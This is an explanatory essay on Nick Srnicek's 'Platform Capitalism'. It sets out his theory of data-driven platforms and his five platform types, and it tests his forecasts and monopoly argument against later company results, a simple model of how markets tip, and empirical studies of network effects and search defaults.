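# Nick Srnicek's "Platform Capitalism": data, network effects and monopoly

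## What does "Platform Capitalism" argue?

*Platform Capitalism* (2017), a short book by Nick Srnicek, a Canadian academic at King's College London, argues that firms such as Google, Amazon, Siemens and Uber all run platforms. Platforms are digital infrastructures on which two or more groups deal with each other while the owner records what they do. In his account, the resulting data has become a raw material of present-day capitalism, and competition for it favours very large firms. The Brazilian newsletter DigiLabour (2019) called the book an academic best-seller.

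The book starts from what Srnicek calls a "simple wager" that we can learn a lot about big technology companies by treating them as firms that must make a profit or lose out to competitors. It sets aside their political ambitions and Silicon Valley's libertarian values, which most of their critics had focused on. Srnicek gave an example of this approach in *The challenges of platform capitalism*, a 2017 article for the British think tank IPPR. Google had drawn rebukes because its Street View cars collected data from household wi-fi as they drove past. Srnicek argues that a firm whose edge over its competitors depends on data will keep pushing at the limits of privacy, whatever its managers believe. He therefore expects more such scandals, even if critics of Google's values, who might call its conduct arrogant, ask it to behave better.

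Srnicek expects readers to object that workers hardly appear as agents in this story. He replies that the labour movement has grown so weak that putting capital first "seems only to reflect reality". This defence is thin, and he does not quite keep to it. When he later predicts trouble for Uber, he bases this partly on the fact that its drivers have begun to strike and form unions.

### An older phrase

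People often credit Srnicek with coining "platform capitalism", but the phrase was in use at least two years before his book. In 2014 Sascha Lobo, who wrote about technology for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, proposed it as a replacement for "sharing economy", then the fashionable name for services like Airbnb and Uber. Sebastian Olma took up the proposal in an essay for the Institute of Network Cultures, quoting Lobo's reasoning that a platform can turn every transaction into an auction, and that auctions drive down costs, including the cost of labour. Olma also argued that the whole purpose of the platform model was to gain a monopoly. In April 2015 Trebor Scholz, an advocate of worker-owned platforms, credited the term to Lobo and to Martin Kenney in Public Seminar's *Platform Cooperativism vs the Sharing Economy*.

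The reference list in Srnicek's book includes Scholz but not Lobo or Kenney, which may have contributed to the mistake. Scholz had defined platform capitalism by subcontracting and rental, with large payouts to a few people. Srnicek broadened the term to include search engines, cloud computing and factory software, made data central to it, and added a history going back to the 1970s.

### The long downturn

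Srnicek bases that history on the historian Robert Brenner's theory of why capitalist firms behave as they do. Peasants with their own land could feed themselves without selling anything. People without land have to buy what they need, so they have to sell something first, and a producer whose costs are too high soon has no customers. Everyone who depends on the market in this way is under pressure to cut costs, whether or not they are greedy, and new technology is one of the main ways to do it.

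After the Second World War, American manufacturers dominated the world market because the war had wrecked their nearest competitors. Japanese and German firms then rebuilt, with cheaper labour, skilled workforces and favourable exchange rates, and by the mid-1960s they were undercutting American prices. The older producers kept their plants and stayed in the market, so the world had more manufacturing capacity than it could use profitably. Prices fell, and American profits fell with them. Shifts in exchange rates later passed the problem on to Japan and Germany, while South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and eventually China added more factories. Brenner calls the resulting decades of weak manufacturing profits the long downturn.

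Manufacturers responded to the downturn by copying the Japanese system of lean production, which keeps stocks and staff to a minimum, and by trying to break the power of the unions. Both led toward outsourcing. Companies first sent manufacturing abroad for goods that could travel by ship. In the 1990s, as communications improved, they also moved services that needed no face-to-face contact, such as data entry and customer service. Nike, which kept design and branding at home and handed production to contractors in poor countries, became the model. None of this ended the downturn, because competitors in other countries were cutting costs too.

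Investors, meanwhile, were looking for profits outside manufacturing, and in the late 1990s they turned to the internet. By Srnicek's figures, they put more than $256 billion into over 50,000 companies formed to make money from it. Many of these companies had no profits, and some had no revenue. The idea was to grow fast, dominate a new industry and make money later. Most of these hopes ended with the crash of 2000, but the cables, servers and software remained, and later firms built on them.

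The boom also set a lasting pattern for economic policy. When the boom began to falter, the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates to keep share prices up, on the theory that households and companies that feel richer will spend and invest more. Brenner calls this asset-price Keynesianism. Central banks did the same on a far larger scale after the financial crisis of 2008. The Federal Reserve cut its target rate from 5.25 per cent in August 2007 to between zero and 0.25 per cent in December 2008. Safe investments then paid almost nothing. American companies, especially technology companies, also held large amounts of cash, some $1.9 trillion by January 2016, much of it in tax havens. Investors accepted more risk in the hope of a decent return, and some of their money went to start-ups that had never made a profit. High unemployment also provided start-ups with workers who would take whatever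 job they could get.

The last part of this chain explains some platforms much better than others. Cheap money after 2008 explains well how Uber could lose so much for so long. It explains little about Google, which raised its venture capital in 1998 and 1999 and by 2016 was one of the companies with too much cash. The crash of 2000 matters more for Google, because investors stopped paying for growth alone. The company had to find revenue, and it did so by using its records of what people searched for.

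### Data as a raw material

Srnicek defines data narrowly, as information that something happened, and distinguishes it from knowledge, which is information about why it happened. An online shop may record that a customer filled a basket at nine in the evening and left without paying. This record is data, but the shop may never learn the customer's reason, which would be knowledge. Data can include knowledge but need not, and a firm can use many such records without understanding the people behind them.

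Platform Capitalism treats data as a raw material that comes from users' activities, such as searches, journeys, purchases and messages. Srnicek borrows the term "raw material" from Marx, who applied it to ore only once miners had dug it out. On this analogy, users' activity is like the seam, and the firm that records it does the mining. Srnicek rejects other theorists' view that the users themselves are unpaid workers. A firm needs sensors or software to capture each event and machines to store the record. This equipment uses electricity, and Srnicek calculates that the internet as a whole accounts for about 9.2 per cent of the world's consumption. The firm also needs labour, because most data are useless until someone has cleaned and standardised them, and people may have to enter by hand the examples from which an algorithm learns.

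Srnicek also compares data to oil, which firms extract, refine and put to many uses. The comparison works for refining but fails in one respect, because a firm can reuse data, unlike oil, and so can anyone who obtains a copy. Data are valuable to a firm because its competitors cannot access them.

Srnicek lists five uses:

- Data train algorithms and make them better than a competitor's.
- They allow a firm to coordinate workers and to outsource their work, as Uber does when it matches a passenger with a nearby driver who is not its employee.
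- They help manufacturers to run production more efficiently and to change it more easily.
- They make it possible to turn a low-margin good into a high-margin service. Rolls Royce moved from selling jet engines to charging airlines for each hour of use, maintenance included, and its engineers follow the wear on every engine through sensors.
- Analysis of data produces further data, which the firm can analyse in turn.

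Older companies were badly placed to do any of this. A manufacturer left most of the information about its production process unrecorded, and after selling a product it heard nothing more about the customer or how the product performed. A platform owner stands between the parties to a transaction, which takes place on the owner's equipment, so recording it costs almost nothing extra. In the IPPR article, Srnicek gives the example of John Deere, a farm machinery maker that has been building a platform to connect farmers, seed producers, chemical producers and the sensors on its tractors. It can use the data to improve its machines and better predict when and where a farmer should plant a given crop.

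The book's own cases show that the contrast is one of degree. Lean manufacturers already tracked stocks and deliveries along their supply chains, and the supermarket chain Tesco has long used a loyalty card to track its customers' purchases. Srnicek says that by the 2000s firms could cheaply collect much more data.

### The four characteristics of a platform

Srnicek identifies four characteristics of platforms: they act as intermediaries between groups of users, depend on network effects, use cross-subsidisation to attract users, and operate under rules set by their owners.

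Google's search engine connects people looking for information, the websites that have it, and advertisers who want to reach those people. As the intermediary, Google has a record of what a large part of the public wants at any moment. It sells advertisers space and the promise that its software will show their advertisements to the right users, but it does not give them the personal records.

A network effect exists when a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. People join Facebook, for example, because their friends and family are already there. Google's users benefit from one another less directly, because each search adds to the data Google uses to improve its results, and better results attract more searches. Srnicek treats both as network effects and concludes that platforms naturally tend toward monopoly, a step that needs more argument than he gives it here.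 He adds that platforms face few of the usual obstacles to growth. In an essay for the LSE, he gives the example of Uber, which can expand into a new city by renting more servers, whereas an industrial firm would have to build a factory.

Because the number of users matters so much, platforms often use cross-subsidisation, in which one part of a firm charges little or nothing to attract users and another part makes up the loss. Google offers email free and earns its money from advertising, which brought in 89 per cent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2016. Under the lean doctrine of earlier decades, a manager would have closed or sold a service that earned nothing, but on a platform that service may be what attracts the customers.

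Finally, Google decides how the groups may deal with each other. Advertisers buy space in an automated auction that Google designed and runs. Uber is Srnicek's more striking example. It predicts where passengers will want cars and raises prices before the demand arrives, even though it presents itself as a neutral meeting place for supply and demand. Its app has also shown passengers phantom cabs that made supply look greater than it was. A platform owner's rules also leave room for others to build things the owner never planned, such as outside developers' apps for Facebook, which bring in more users.

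Uber fits the third characteristic less well. The book puts Uber's losses in China at $1 billion a year, and most of the money to cover losses like these came from investors. This subsidy comes from outside the firm rather than from another part of it, and it lasts only as long as investors are willing to provide it. Apple is also an awkward case. Srnicek uses its App Store to illustrate what a platform is, but explains in a note that he leaves the company out of his analysis because 68 per cent of its revenue came from iPhones and only 8 per cent from iTunes and the App Store. The concept seems to describe parts of companies better than whole companies.

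### Rent

Srnicek considers much of what platform owners earn to be rent, which is income from controlling access to something others need rather than from producing something. The owner of the only bridge over a river can charge a toll for as long as people have to cross. He sees Uber's share of each fare as similar, since the driver provides the car, the fuel and the work, and Uber controls the software that matches drivers with passengers.

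However, Srnicek never defines "rent", and he uses the word for rather different payments. He also applies it to the fees Amazon charges other companies for computing power. But Amazon has to build and run the data centres, so at least part of the fee pays for a service it produces. How much of the fee is rent in the stricter sense depends on whether customers could switch to a competitor.

When a platform's profits are rent, they come out of other firms' revenue, so the growth of platforms does little for an economy already weakened by the long downturn. Srnicek expects this in manufacturing, with the owners of factory platforms taking a larger share of the revenue and leaving manufacturers with even less.

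## What are the five types of platform, and how have they fared?

Srnicek sorts platforms into five types: advertising, cloud, industrial, product and lean. He expected most of them to survive an economic crisis, but he worried about those that depend on advertising and expected most lean platforms, such as Uber, to fail.

| Type | Srnicek's examples | Source of income | Main use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
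| Advertising | Google, Facebook | Sale of advertising space | Matching advertisements to users |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, Salesforce | Rental of computing power and software | Learning how other businesses operate |
| Industrial | GE's Predix, Siemens's MindSphere | Fees for systems that link factory machines | Monitoring machines and supplies |
| Product | Rolls Royce, Zipcar, Spotify | Charges for using a good, or subscriptions | Planning maintenance and improving the good |
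| Lean | Uber, Airbnb | A cut of each transaction | Matching customers with workers, setting prices |

### Advertising platforms

An advertising platform records what people do on its own services and tracks them across the rest of the web with cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Data scientists and machine-learning programs then work out which users are likely to buy what. Facebook depended on advertising even more than Google did, with 96.6 per cent of its revenue coming from advertisers in early 2016.

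Srnicek called advertising a precarious source of income. Companies cut it in hard times. Between 2007 and 2012, ad spending fell by half in Greece and by a third in Spain. Forecasters expected growth in digital advertising to slow from 14.7 per cent a year to 9.5 per cent, and the use of ad blockers nearly doubled in 2015. If the money ran short, he thought, Google would have to charge for its services in some way or give up expensive experiments such as driverless cars.

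Google's advertising revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was $212.4 billion, 11 per cent more than a year earlier, according to a summary of its parent company Alphabet's filing (Game Industry Library, 2025). Advertising's share of Alphabet's revenue still fell to 73.5 per cent, because other businesses grew faster. Cloud computing revenue grew by 31 per cent, to $41.0 billion. Srnicek thought a slump in advertising would force Google to rely more on other businesses, and it has done much of this while its advertising revenue kept growing.

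Facebook's parent company, Meta, has hardly diversified, and advertising still brought in about 98 per cent of its revenue in 2024. In 2022 it came closest to the trouble Srnicek described, when its revenue fell by about 1 per cent, partly because Apple had decided the year before to make apps ask iPhone users for permission to track them. Growth soon returned, but the episode supports part of Srnicek's worry, since another company had changed the rules on which Meta's income depended.

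The lawyer Richard Godden, who reviewed the book for CEME, a British think tank on business ethics, objects to calling Google's model cross-subsidisation. Commercial television stations and free local newspapers have always given something away to sell advertising space, and he sees nothing wrong with this. His point is fair for the search engine, where the free service and the advertisements appear on the same page, but weaker for driverless cars, which Google paid for with advertising profits.

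### Cloud platforms

Amazon Web Services (AWS) began as a system for internal use. Amazon's warehouses and deliveries had become so complex that it needed a quick way to set up new services, so it built a shared stock of computing equipment and software for those services to use. It then saw that it could rent the same thing to other firms. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, compared this to factories' move from running their own generators to buying electricity from a central supplier. A firm that rents from AWS needs no servers of its own and can do without much of its IT department.

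AWS had nearly $8 billion in revenue in 2015, with profit margins of about 30 per cent, and in early 2016 it made more profit than Amazon's core retail business. Srnicek concluded that, in terms of profitability, Amazon was "more the future than Google, Facebook, or Uber".

Srnicek was right about AWS's growth. Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times the figure for the whole of 2015. AWS brought in less than a quarter of Amazon's sales but about 63 per cent of its operating profit ($17.8 billion of $28.1 billion). Amazon also announced new AWS agreements with Meta and Salesforce, so some of the other platforms Srnicek discusses rent from AWS.

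The comparison with Google has held up less well. In 2024 Alphabet made a net profit of about $100 billion and Amazon about $59 billion, and most of Alphabet's revenue still came from advertising. Amazon has also become a large seller of advertising. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) puts its advertising sales at $19.6 billion for the quarter, up 11 per cent. Amazon does not publish its advertising profit, but these sales were almost twice the combined operating profit of its North American and international segments, which include its shops. Much of Amazon's retail profit may therefore come from the business model that Srnicek thought would not last.

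The cloud business also needs enormous investment. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion the year before (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Most of the 2026 spending was for data centres for artificial intelligence. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. Srnicek expected the big platforms to become owners of infrastructure and spend heavily on it. But having to keep building at this rate is a considerable risk, because the customers may not come.

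Data plays a smaller part here than Srnicek's theory suggests. He argues that a company can keep collecting data from software it rents out, but loses touch with the buyer when it sells the software. He admits that some of the customers' data remains hidden from Amazon, and he gives no example of Amazon profiting from the rest. The fees that customers pay for computing are enough to explain AWS's profits.

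### Industrial platforms

An industrial platform puts sensors and computer chips into a factory's machines, attaches trackers to its supplies and connects everything over the internet. The system can then detect when a part is wearing out or adjust the assembly line for the next order. At a test factory run by the chemicals company BASF, each bottle of soap on the line could have its own fragrance, colour and label. Supporters claimed that such systems would cut labour costs by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 40 per cent.

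However, machines from different makers and decades must be able to exchange data. General Electric (GE) and Siemens each set out to supply the common system, with tools for analysing the data and an app store for factories. Siemens spent over €4 billion on its effort, including a platform called MindSphere. GE's chief digital officer said of the contest, "It's winner takes all." Srnicek reported that GE's platform, Predix, was bringing in $5 billion and that GE expected to triple this by 2020. He thought factories would be locked into one system or the other, because neither company would let its platform communicate with its rival's.

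GE fell far short of its $15 billion target, which was for its digital business as a whole. In 2017 it gave up its plan to run Predix from its own data centres and turned to Amazon and Microsoft. In December 2018 it announced plans for a separate industrial software company with annual revenue of $1.2 billion. When GE finished splitting into three companies in 2024, the software went to the energy business, GE Vernova. Siemens has done better with industrial software in general, but in 2023 it renamed MindSphere "Insights Hub", which it now sells as one product among many.

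This was the book's worst forecast about a type it considered safe. Srnicek largely accepted the two companies' stated ambitions and assumed that network effects would work in factories as they do on Facebook. But a soap factory gains little when a power station joins the same platform. Their machines differ, engineers have to adapt the software to each site, and a manufacturer has good reason to withhold its production data from a supplier that also serves its competitors. His more general prediction, that the industrial internet would not rescue manufacturing from overcapacity, did not depend on Predix succeeding.

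### Product platforms

Rolls Royce is Srnicek's main example of a company that turns a good into a service. Selling jet engines is a poor business because three large manufacturers compete hard. Maintenance has margins about seven times higher, by one estimate he cites, but outside repair firms can easily take the work. Rolls Royce charges by the hour for its engines, with repairs and spare parts included, which helps it keep that work. The engines' sensors send data from each flight to a centre in Britain, where the company combines them with information about weather and air traffic. It can then plan repairs before a part fails, which an outside firm without the data would find hard to match. The data also help its engineers design engines that last longer and burn less fuel.

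Airlines usually still buy or lease their engines and pay an hourly fee for upkeep, although Srnicek says they no longer buy them. The arrangement is also older than he suggests. The British engine maker Bristol Siddeley, which Rolls-Royce later took over, offered "power by the hour" in 1962, long before anyone could collect data from every flight, so sensors improved an existing business model.

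The model also exposes the company to a risk that a seller of engines would mostly avoid. When airlines grounded their fleets in 2020, flying hours collapsed, and so did the income Rolls-Royce earned from them. It made heavy losses and had to raise new capital from its shareholders. It has since recovered strongly, so Srnicek was right that product platforms could survive a crisis, though Rolls-Royce only narrowly did.

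Spotify charges for access to music instead of selling copies. Srnicek saw such services as the music industry's way of earning money again after people had learned to download songs for free. Subscribers to music services had risen from 8 million in 2010 to 41 million in 2014, and he expected subscriptions to overtake downloads in digital revenue, which they did. He linked the appeal of subscriptions to stagnant wages, since people with little saved can more easily afford a small regular fee than a large purchase. This explanation fits his other examples, cars and houses, better than it fits music, because albums were cheap enough that few people had to save up for them.

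Spotify made its first full-year profit, about €1.1 billion, in 2024. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the owners of the music. Its position is very different from that of Zipcar, a car-rental company that Srnicek places in the same category because it owns the vehicles it rents out.

### Lean platforms

Lean platforms leave almost everything except the software to others. Uber's drivers pay for repairs and insurance, and Airbnb's hosts provide the rooms. In the United States, Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors and so avoids paying for benefits, overtime and sick days. Srnicek puts the saving at around 30 per cent of labour costs. Uber also rented servers from Amazon and used Google's maps. It kept the data, which it used to plan routes and to check whether its drivers were also working for competitors.

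Srnicek wrote that such models "seem likely to fall apart in the coming years". His reasons were practical:

- People do not need their homes cleaned often enough to support a company with low margins.
- Skilled workers can leave the platform and deal with their customers directly.
- Thousands of amateurs with their own cars or mops cost more than a professional service that buys in bulk.
- Drivers were starting to win rights that would raise costs.
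- Investors would eventually stop covering the losses.

Srnicek expected many of the companies to close within a couple of years and others to become luxury services. He acknowledged that Uber was unusual, because so many people need to travel at any given moment.

Several small companies failed much as he predicted. Homejoy, a house-cleaning service backed by Google, charged less than its costs and collapsed, partly because cleaners could earn more on their own. The meal-delivery companies Sprig and Munchery closed in 2017 and 2019. But Instacart, which delivers groceries and was losing money on 60 per cent of its business when he wrote, was profitable by the time it went public in 2023. Airbnb made its first full-year profit, $1.9 billion, in 2022, and made about $2.6 billion in 2024.

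Uber first made a full-year operating profit in 2023, a year it called "an inflection point". For 2025, AlphaStreet reports a net profit of $10.05 billion on revenue of $52.02 billion. Nearly half of that profit came from a single tax benefit of $4.9 billion, but Uber also generated $9.8 billion in free cash flow. In the third quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of $1.4 billion on 4.1 billion trips, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. That profit was a little over 2 per cent of gross bookings, which are everything customers pay, including the drivers' and restaurants' share. Margins are still thin, as Srnicek said, but Uber is now large enough to make a profit on them, and with 215 million monthly users it is not a luxury service for the rich.

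### How Uber survived

Uber got out of its most expensive price wars. In 2016 it traded its Chinese business to its competitor Didi for a stake in Didi, and in 2018 it made a similar deal with Grab in South-East Asia. In 2020 it sold the unit developing driverless cars, which Srnicek had thought might turn Uber into a product platform with its own fleet. Uber now offers rides in other companies' driverless cars.

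Uber also found a second business in food delivery, which kept the company going in 2020, when few people were travelling, and remains important. In *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, Szumski (2026) reports that strong growth in delivery eased some of the concerns about rides.

Higher prices explain less of Uber's growth in 2025, which the company attributes mainly to new customers and more frequent use. Its figures are consistent with this. Uber reported that trips and gross bookings both rose by 22 per cent in the last quarter of that year, so customers were spending about the same per trip as a year earlier. But these figures don't cover the most important period. Fares had already risen sharply around 2021, when drivers were scarce and investors had become less willing to subsidise rides.

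Drivers seem to have paid for part of the improvement, at least in Britain. In a 2025 study, University of Oxford researchers analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing system in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent, and the drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation, fell. The study covers only Britain, so it doesn't show how much of Uber's worldwide profit came from lower pay, and the drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical.

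The legal threat to Uber turned out to be smaller than Srnicek expected. He cited a court case in which lawyers calculated that Uber would owe its drivers $852 million if they were employees. In 2020 California's voters approved a measure that let Uber keep treating them as contractors. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that British drivers had a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay, but Uber kept operating there too. Leaving the price wars and expanding into delivery probably did the most to save the company. Whether it also gained the monopoly its investors had hoped for depends on how easily drivers and passengers can switch to a competitor.

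### The figures on alternative work

Srnicek presents lean platforms as a small part of a much larger move away from regular jobs. By his figures, the share of American workers in "alternative" arrangements, such as contracting, on-call work and temporary agency work, rose from 10.1 per cent in 2005 to 15.8 per cent in 2015. He concludes that these arrangements accounted for all the net growth in American jobs over the decade.

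The second figure came from a survey by the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, who had tried to repeat an official survey after the government stopped paying for it. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics ran the official survey again in 2017, it found 10.1 per cent, no more than in 2005. Katz and Krueger re-examined their work and concluded in 2019 that the true increase was probably one or two percentage points. The weak job market of 2015 and differences between the surveys accounted for much of the rest. The Bureau again found about 10 per cent in its next survey, in 2023.

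So the claim about job growth is wrong, though Srnicek could not have known this in 2016. The official survey may miss some platform work, because it asks only about a person's main job and many people drive for Uber on the side. His estimate that lean platforms employed only about 1 per cent of American workers relied on other sources, so the revision does not affect it. But the revision does weaken his explanation of where those workers came from. He argues that in a healthy economy they would have "proper jobs". In his review, Godden calls this nostalgia for the labour market of fifty to seventy years ago. American unemployment fell to very low levels before the pandemic and again after it, yet Uber kept growing, which suggests that desperation was never the only reason people signed up.

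### Problems with the typology

The five types overlap, as Srnicek acknowledges. Amazon belongs in nearly all of them because it runs a marketplace, rents out computing, sells advertisements and hires people for small online tasks through Mechanical Turk. Koh (2017), in *Book Review*, describes them as types that a single corporation may combine. This reading is sensible, and it fits better than a strict classification with Srnicek's prediction that the big platforms would grow more alike as each moved into the others' markets in search of data and strategic positions. Google's growth in cloud computing and Amazon's in advertising are good evidence for this prediction, although the search for profit would explain both moves just as well as the search for data.

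Srnicek defines his platform types by different criteria. "Advertising" describes where the money comes from, "industrial" describes the customers, and "lean" describes what the company does not own, so one company could easily be all three.

Rolls Royce is a more serious difficulty because it is hard to see which two groups it brings together. It sells a service to airlines, as many companies do. Srnicek says in a note that the "users" of a platform can include machines, so Rolls Royce could count as connecting airlines with their engines. By that standard, a photocopier company that monitors its machines remotely and charges by the page would also be a platform, and the word would mean little more than "a business that collects data". The same doubt applies to Zipcar. Spotify fits the definition much better because it connects listeners, record companies and advertisers.

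Srnicek leaves Apple out of his five types because he sees it as mainly a maker of devices, yet he calls it perhaps the leader in locking in platform users. Services brought in about a quarter of Apple's revenue in its 2024 financial year, though that category is broader than the iTunes and App Store sales he had counted. The share of revenue from services is also a poor measure of Apple's power over other companies. The tracking rule that hurt Meta earned Apple little directly, but Apple could impose it because it controlled the software on every iPhone.

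## Do data and network effects lead to monopoly?

Srnicek's argument that platforms tend toward monopoly starts with a loop in which users and the data they produce attract more users. As the leading platform grows, competitors find it harder to offer anything comparable, and its early lead becomes a lasting one. Srnicek adds that some platforms benefit from several such loops at once. Uber, for example, attracts passengers because it has drivers, and drivers because it has passengers. Combining data from different parts of a person's life also helps. A company that holds someone's email, calendar and location data can predict what that person wants better than a company that holds only one of them.

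Srnicek considers the objection that no digital monopoly lasts because new competitors keep disrupting the industry. Britain's House of Lords had used this argument to play down the danger. He answers that a challenger could not topple a company like Google with money alone, because it would also need Google's data and users. Yet he writes that the leaders' positions are "not unassailable", and he expects growing rivalry between the giants. In his article for IPPR, he is less cautious and calls established platforms "virtually unimpeachable" by challengers such as worker-owned co-operatives. He seems to think each giant will keep its core business while competing with the others everywhere else. This view is hard to test, because both a lasting monopoly and fierce competition could count as evidence for it.

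### Four tendencies

Srnicek expects competition between platforms to produce four tendencies:

- **Wider data extraction.** Google bought Nest, which makes heating controls for homes. Srnicek thinks the purchase makes most sense as a way to record what people do at home.
- **Seizing gatekeeper positions.** When people began to use the internet on their phones, Google gave its Android operating system to phone makers for free, to undercut Apple. Android came to run on more than 80 per cent of smartphones.
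- **Convergence on the same markets.** Amazon began as a shop and Google as a search engine, but both moved into internet-connected devices for the home.
- **Closed ecosystems.** Facebook's Free Basics programme gave people in poorer countries free access to Facebook's own services, while other services had to go through Facebook to take part. India rejected it, but more than 25 million people in 37 countries were using it when Srnicek wrote.

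Locking users in fits awkwardly with the rest of Srnicek's argument. If network effects were enough to hold users, a company would have less reason to lock them in. Srnicek also reports that Uber ordered rides from a competitor and then cancelled them to tie up the competitor's drivers, which a company sure of winning through network effects would have had little reason to do.

### When a market tips

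Srnicek counts data feedback as a network effect, but the two work differently. A messaging service is useless to someone whose friends all use another one, however good its software. Someone searching Google for a recipe cares whether the results are good, not who else is searching. A competitor could match those results with better engineers or data from another source, but neither would bring a user's friends to a new messaging service. Data feedback also weakens if more data improve the service only slightly. The legal scholar Hovenkamp (2023) is more careful than Srnicek, writing in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* that a search engine's improvement with use "resembles network effects".

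Even a true network effect need not produce a monopoly. A simple model, which is not from the book, shows why. Two platforms, A and B, are equally good, but users' tastes differ. We can place the users evenly along a line from 0 (those who like A most) to 1 (those who like B most). Let *b* be the strength of the network effect, *t* the strength of taste and *s* the share of users on A. A user at point *x* gets a benefit of *bs* − *tx* from A and *b*(1 − *s*) − *t*(1 − *x*) from B. Everyone sees the current share and then chooses again. The users who choose A are those to the left of the point where the two benefits are equal, so A's next share is

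1/2 + (*b*/2*t*)(2*s* − 1),

kept between 0 and 1. In other words, each round multiplies A's distance from an even split by *b*/*t*. If A starts with 60 per cent, its share develops as follows:

| Round | Weak network effect (*b* = 6, *t* = 10) | Strong network effect (*b* = 15, *t* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 56% | 65% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 52.2% | 83.75% |
| 4 | 51.3% | 100% |

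Users attract other users in both columns, but the market tips to one platform only when the network effect is stronger than the differences in taste. Srnicek shows that network effects exist but assumes they are strong enough to outweigh those differences. The model leaves out prices, differences in quality and the difficulty of switching platforms, any of which could change the result.

### Multi-homing

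Multi-homing weakens tipping because it makes a platform's size matter less. If every driver works for both Uber and Lyft, a passenger finds the same cars on either app, and the larger app has no advantage. Suppose that the users in the strong case above are passengers who care about the number of drivers. If 40 per cent of drivers work for both apps, and the rest split between the apps in the same proportions as the passengers, the shared drivers benefit both apps equally. The effective value of *b* then falls from 15 to 9, which is less than *t*, so A's lead shrinks.

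Uber has many more American customers than Lyft, but it has not driven Lyft out. The economist Chiara Farronato, in *Debunking the Myth of Network Effects*, suggests that differences in taste may explain why the two still compete. Multi-homing, where people use both services, is at least as likely an explanation, since the services are so similar. A newcomer can also take on Uber one city at a time, because a driver in Boston is no use to a passenger in Chicago. Facebook's users can also belong to several social networks, but a second network is of little use to them until their friends join it.

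### A merger of two pet-sitting platforms

Economists find network effects hard to measure because a platform usually grows for several reasons at once. *Dog Eat Dog* (Farronato, Fong and Fradkin, 2022) avoids this problem by studying a merger. In March 2017 Rover, the largest American platform for finding pet sitters, announced that it was buying its closest competitor, DogVacay. By early July Rover had shut DogVacay down and invited DogVacay's users to move their accounts to Rover.

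The researchers had booking records from both platforms, before and after the merger. Rover's share of the market varied widely between zip codes. The merger brought many new users where that share had been small, but changed little where it was already above 80 per cent. They used the second group for comparison and matched zip codes by their number of active sitters.

They found a clear network effect. Rover's existing customers made about 26 per cent more bookings in places where Rover had held less than a fifth of the market, and about 17 per cent more where it had held between 20 and 60 per cent. But bookings by DogVacay's customers fell by at least 10 per cent relative to those of Rover customers who experienced a similar change in platform size, and many left altogether. Some had probably lost touch with a sitter they liked, and others may have started to deal with their sitter directly.

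The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Total bookings did not rise significantly even where the two platforms had been about equal, where a strong network effect should have helped most. People who had never used either platform also did no better with one platform than with two.

This tests whether one platform serves users better than two, rather than whether a market will tip, but the history of the two companies also bears on tipping. After about five years of competition, Rover still had only 25 per cent more overnight dog-boarding business than DogVacay. Few people used both platforms (3.3 per cent of owners and 7.6 per cent of sitters), although those sitters handled 27 per cent of bookings. Rover then bought DogVacay, its main competitor, which was reportedly struggling to keep up with the venture capital flowing into Rover. Srnicek also expects platforms to buy competitors,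 but Rover seems to have eliminated this one through its funding rather than through the network effect.

The result may not carry over to every platform. Dog owners often want the same sitter again, while few ride-hailing passengers mind which driver they get. Farronato and colleagues think a merger would be less likely to drive customers away in ride-hailing. Their records also end in January 2018, only about six months after DogVacay closed.

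### Why people stay with Google

Google is a better test of data feedback, since people searching the web gain little from each other's presence. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, first released in 2025, recruited 2,354 American desktop users for an experiment. A browser extension recorded their searches. Almost all of them mainly used Google, and the researchers assigned them at random to a control group or one of three treatments:

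- Some had to choose a default search engine, with help to set it up. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing.
- Some received an offer of money, usually $10, to use the other search engine for two weeks, after which they had to choose again. At $10, 58 per cent of the Google users switched to Bing, and a third of these kept it when the payments ended.
- Some received $10 to change their default for two days, and then heard nothing more. Of the Google users, 81 per cent accepted. Among those who made the change, Bing's share was still 46 per cent two months later.

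In the last group, 42 per cent of those still using Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38 per cent said they preferred Bing. So defaults matter partly because people do not pay attention to them, and partly because people who never try Bing underestimate it. The researchers estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 per cent if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good each search engine was. Google would still be far ahead because most people prefer it.

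The researchers also used Bing's internal records to estimate how more data would affect its results. They calculate that with Google's data, the share of searches in which a Bing user clicks on a result would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. Each doubling of the data adds about the same small amount. Better results may not attract many users either. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, they rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. This drop was not statistically significant, although the true effect could be as large as 9 points. The researchers conclude that giving Bing Google's data would hardly change market shares.

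If this is right, data feedback does little to protect Google from Bing, and Srnicek's loop is weak in one of his main examples. However, Allcott and colleagues call their estimate about data more speculative than their other results. The estimate is also for a company that already has a lot of data. A newcomer with almost none would gain much more from each additional search, so data could still keep small competitors out. The experiment did not cover phones, where switching may be harder.

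### The Google ruling

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its competitors combined, and nineteen times as many on phones. Mehta gave data more weight than the economists do. He found that records of what users click on improve search results, and that Google's contracts had kept competitors from getting enough of these records.

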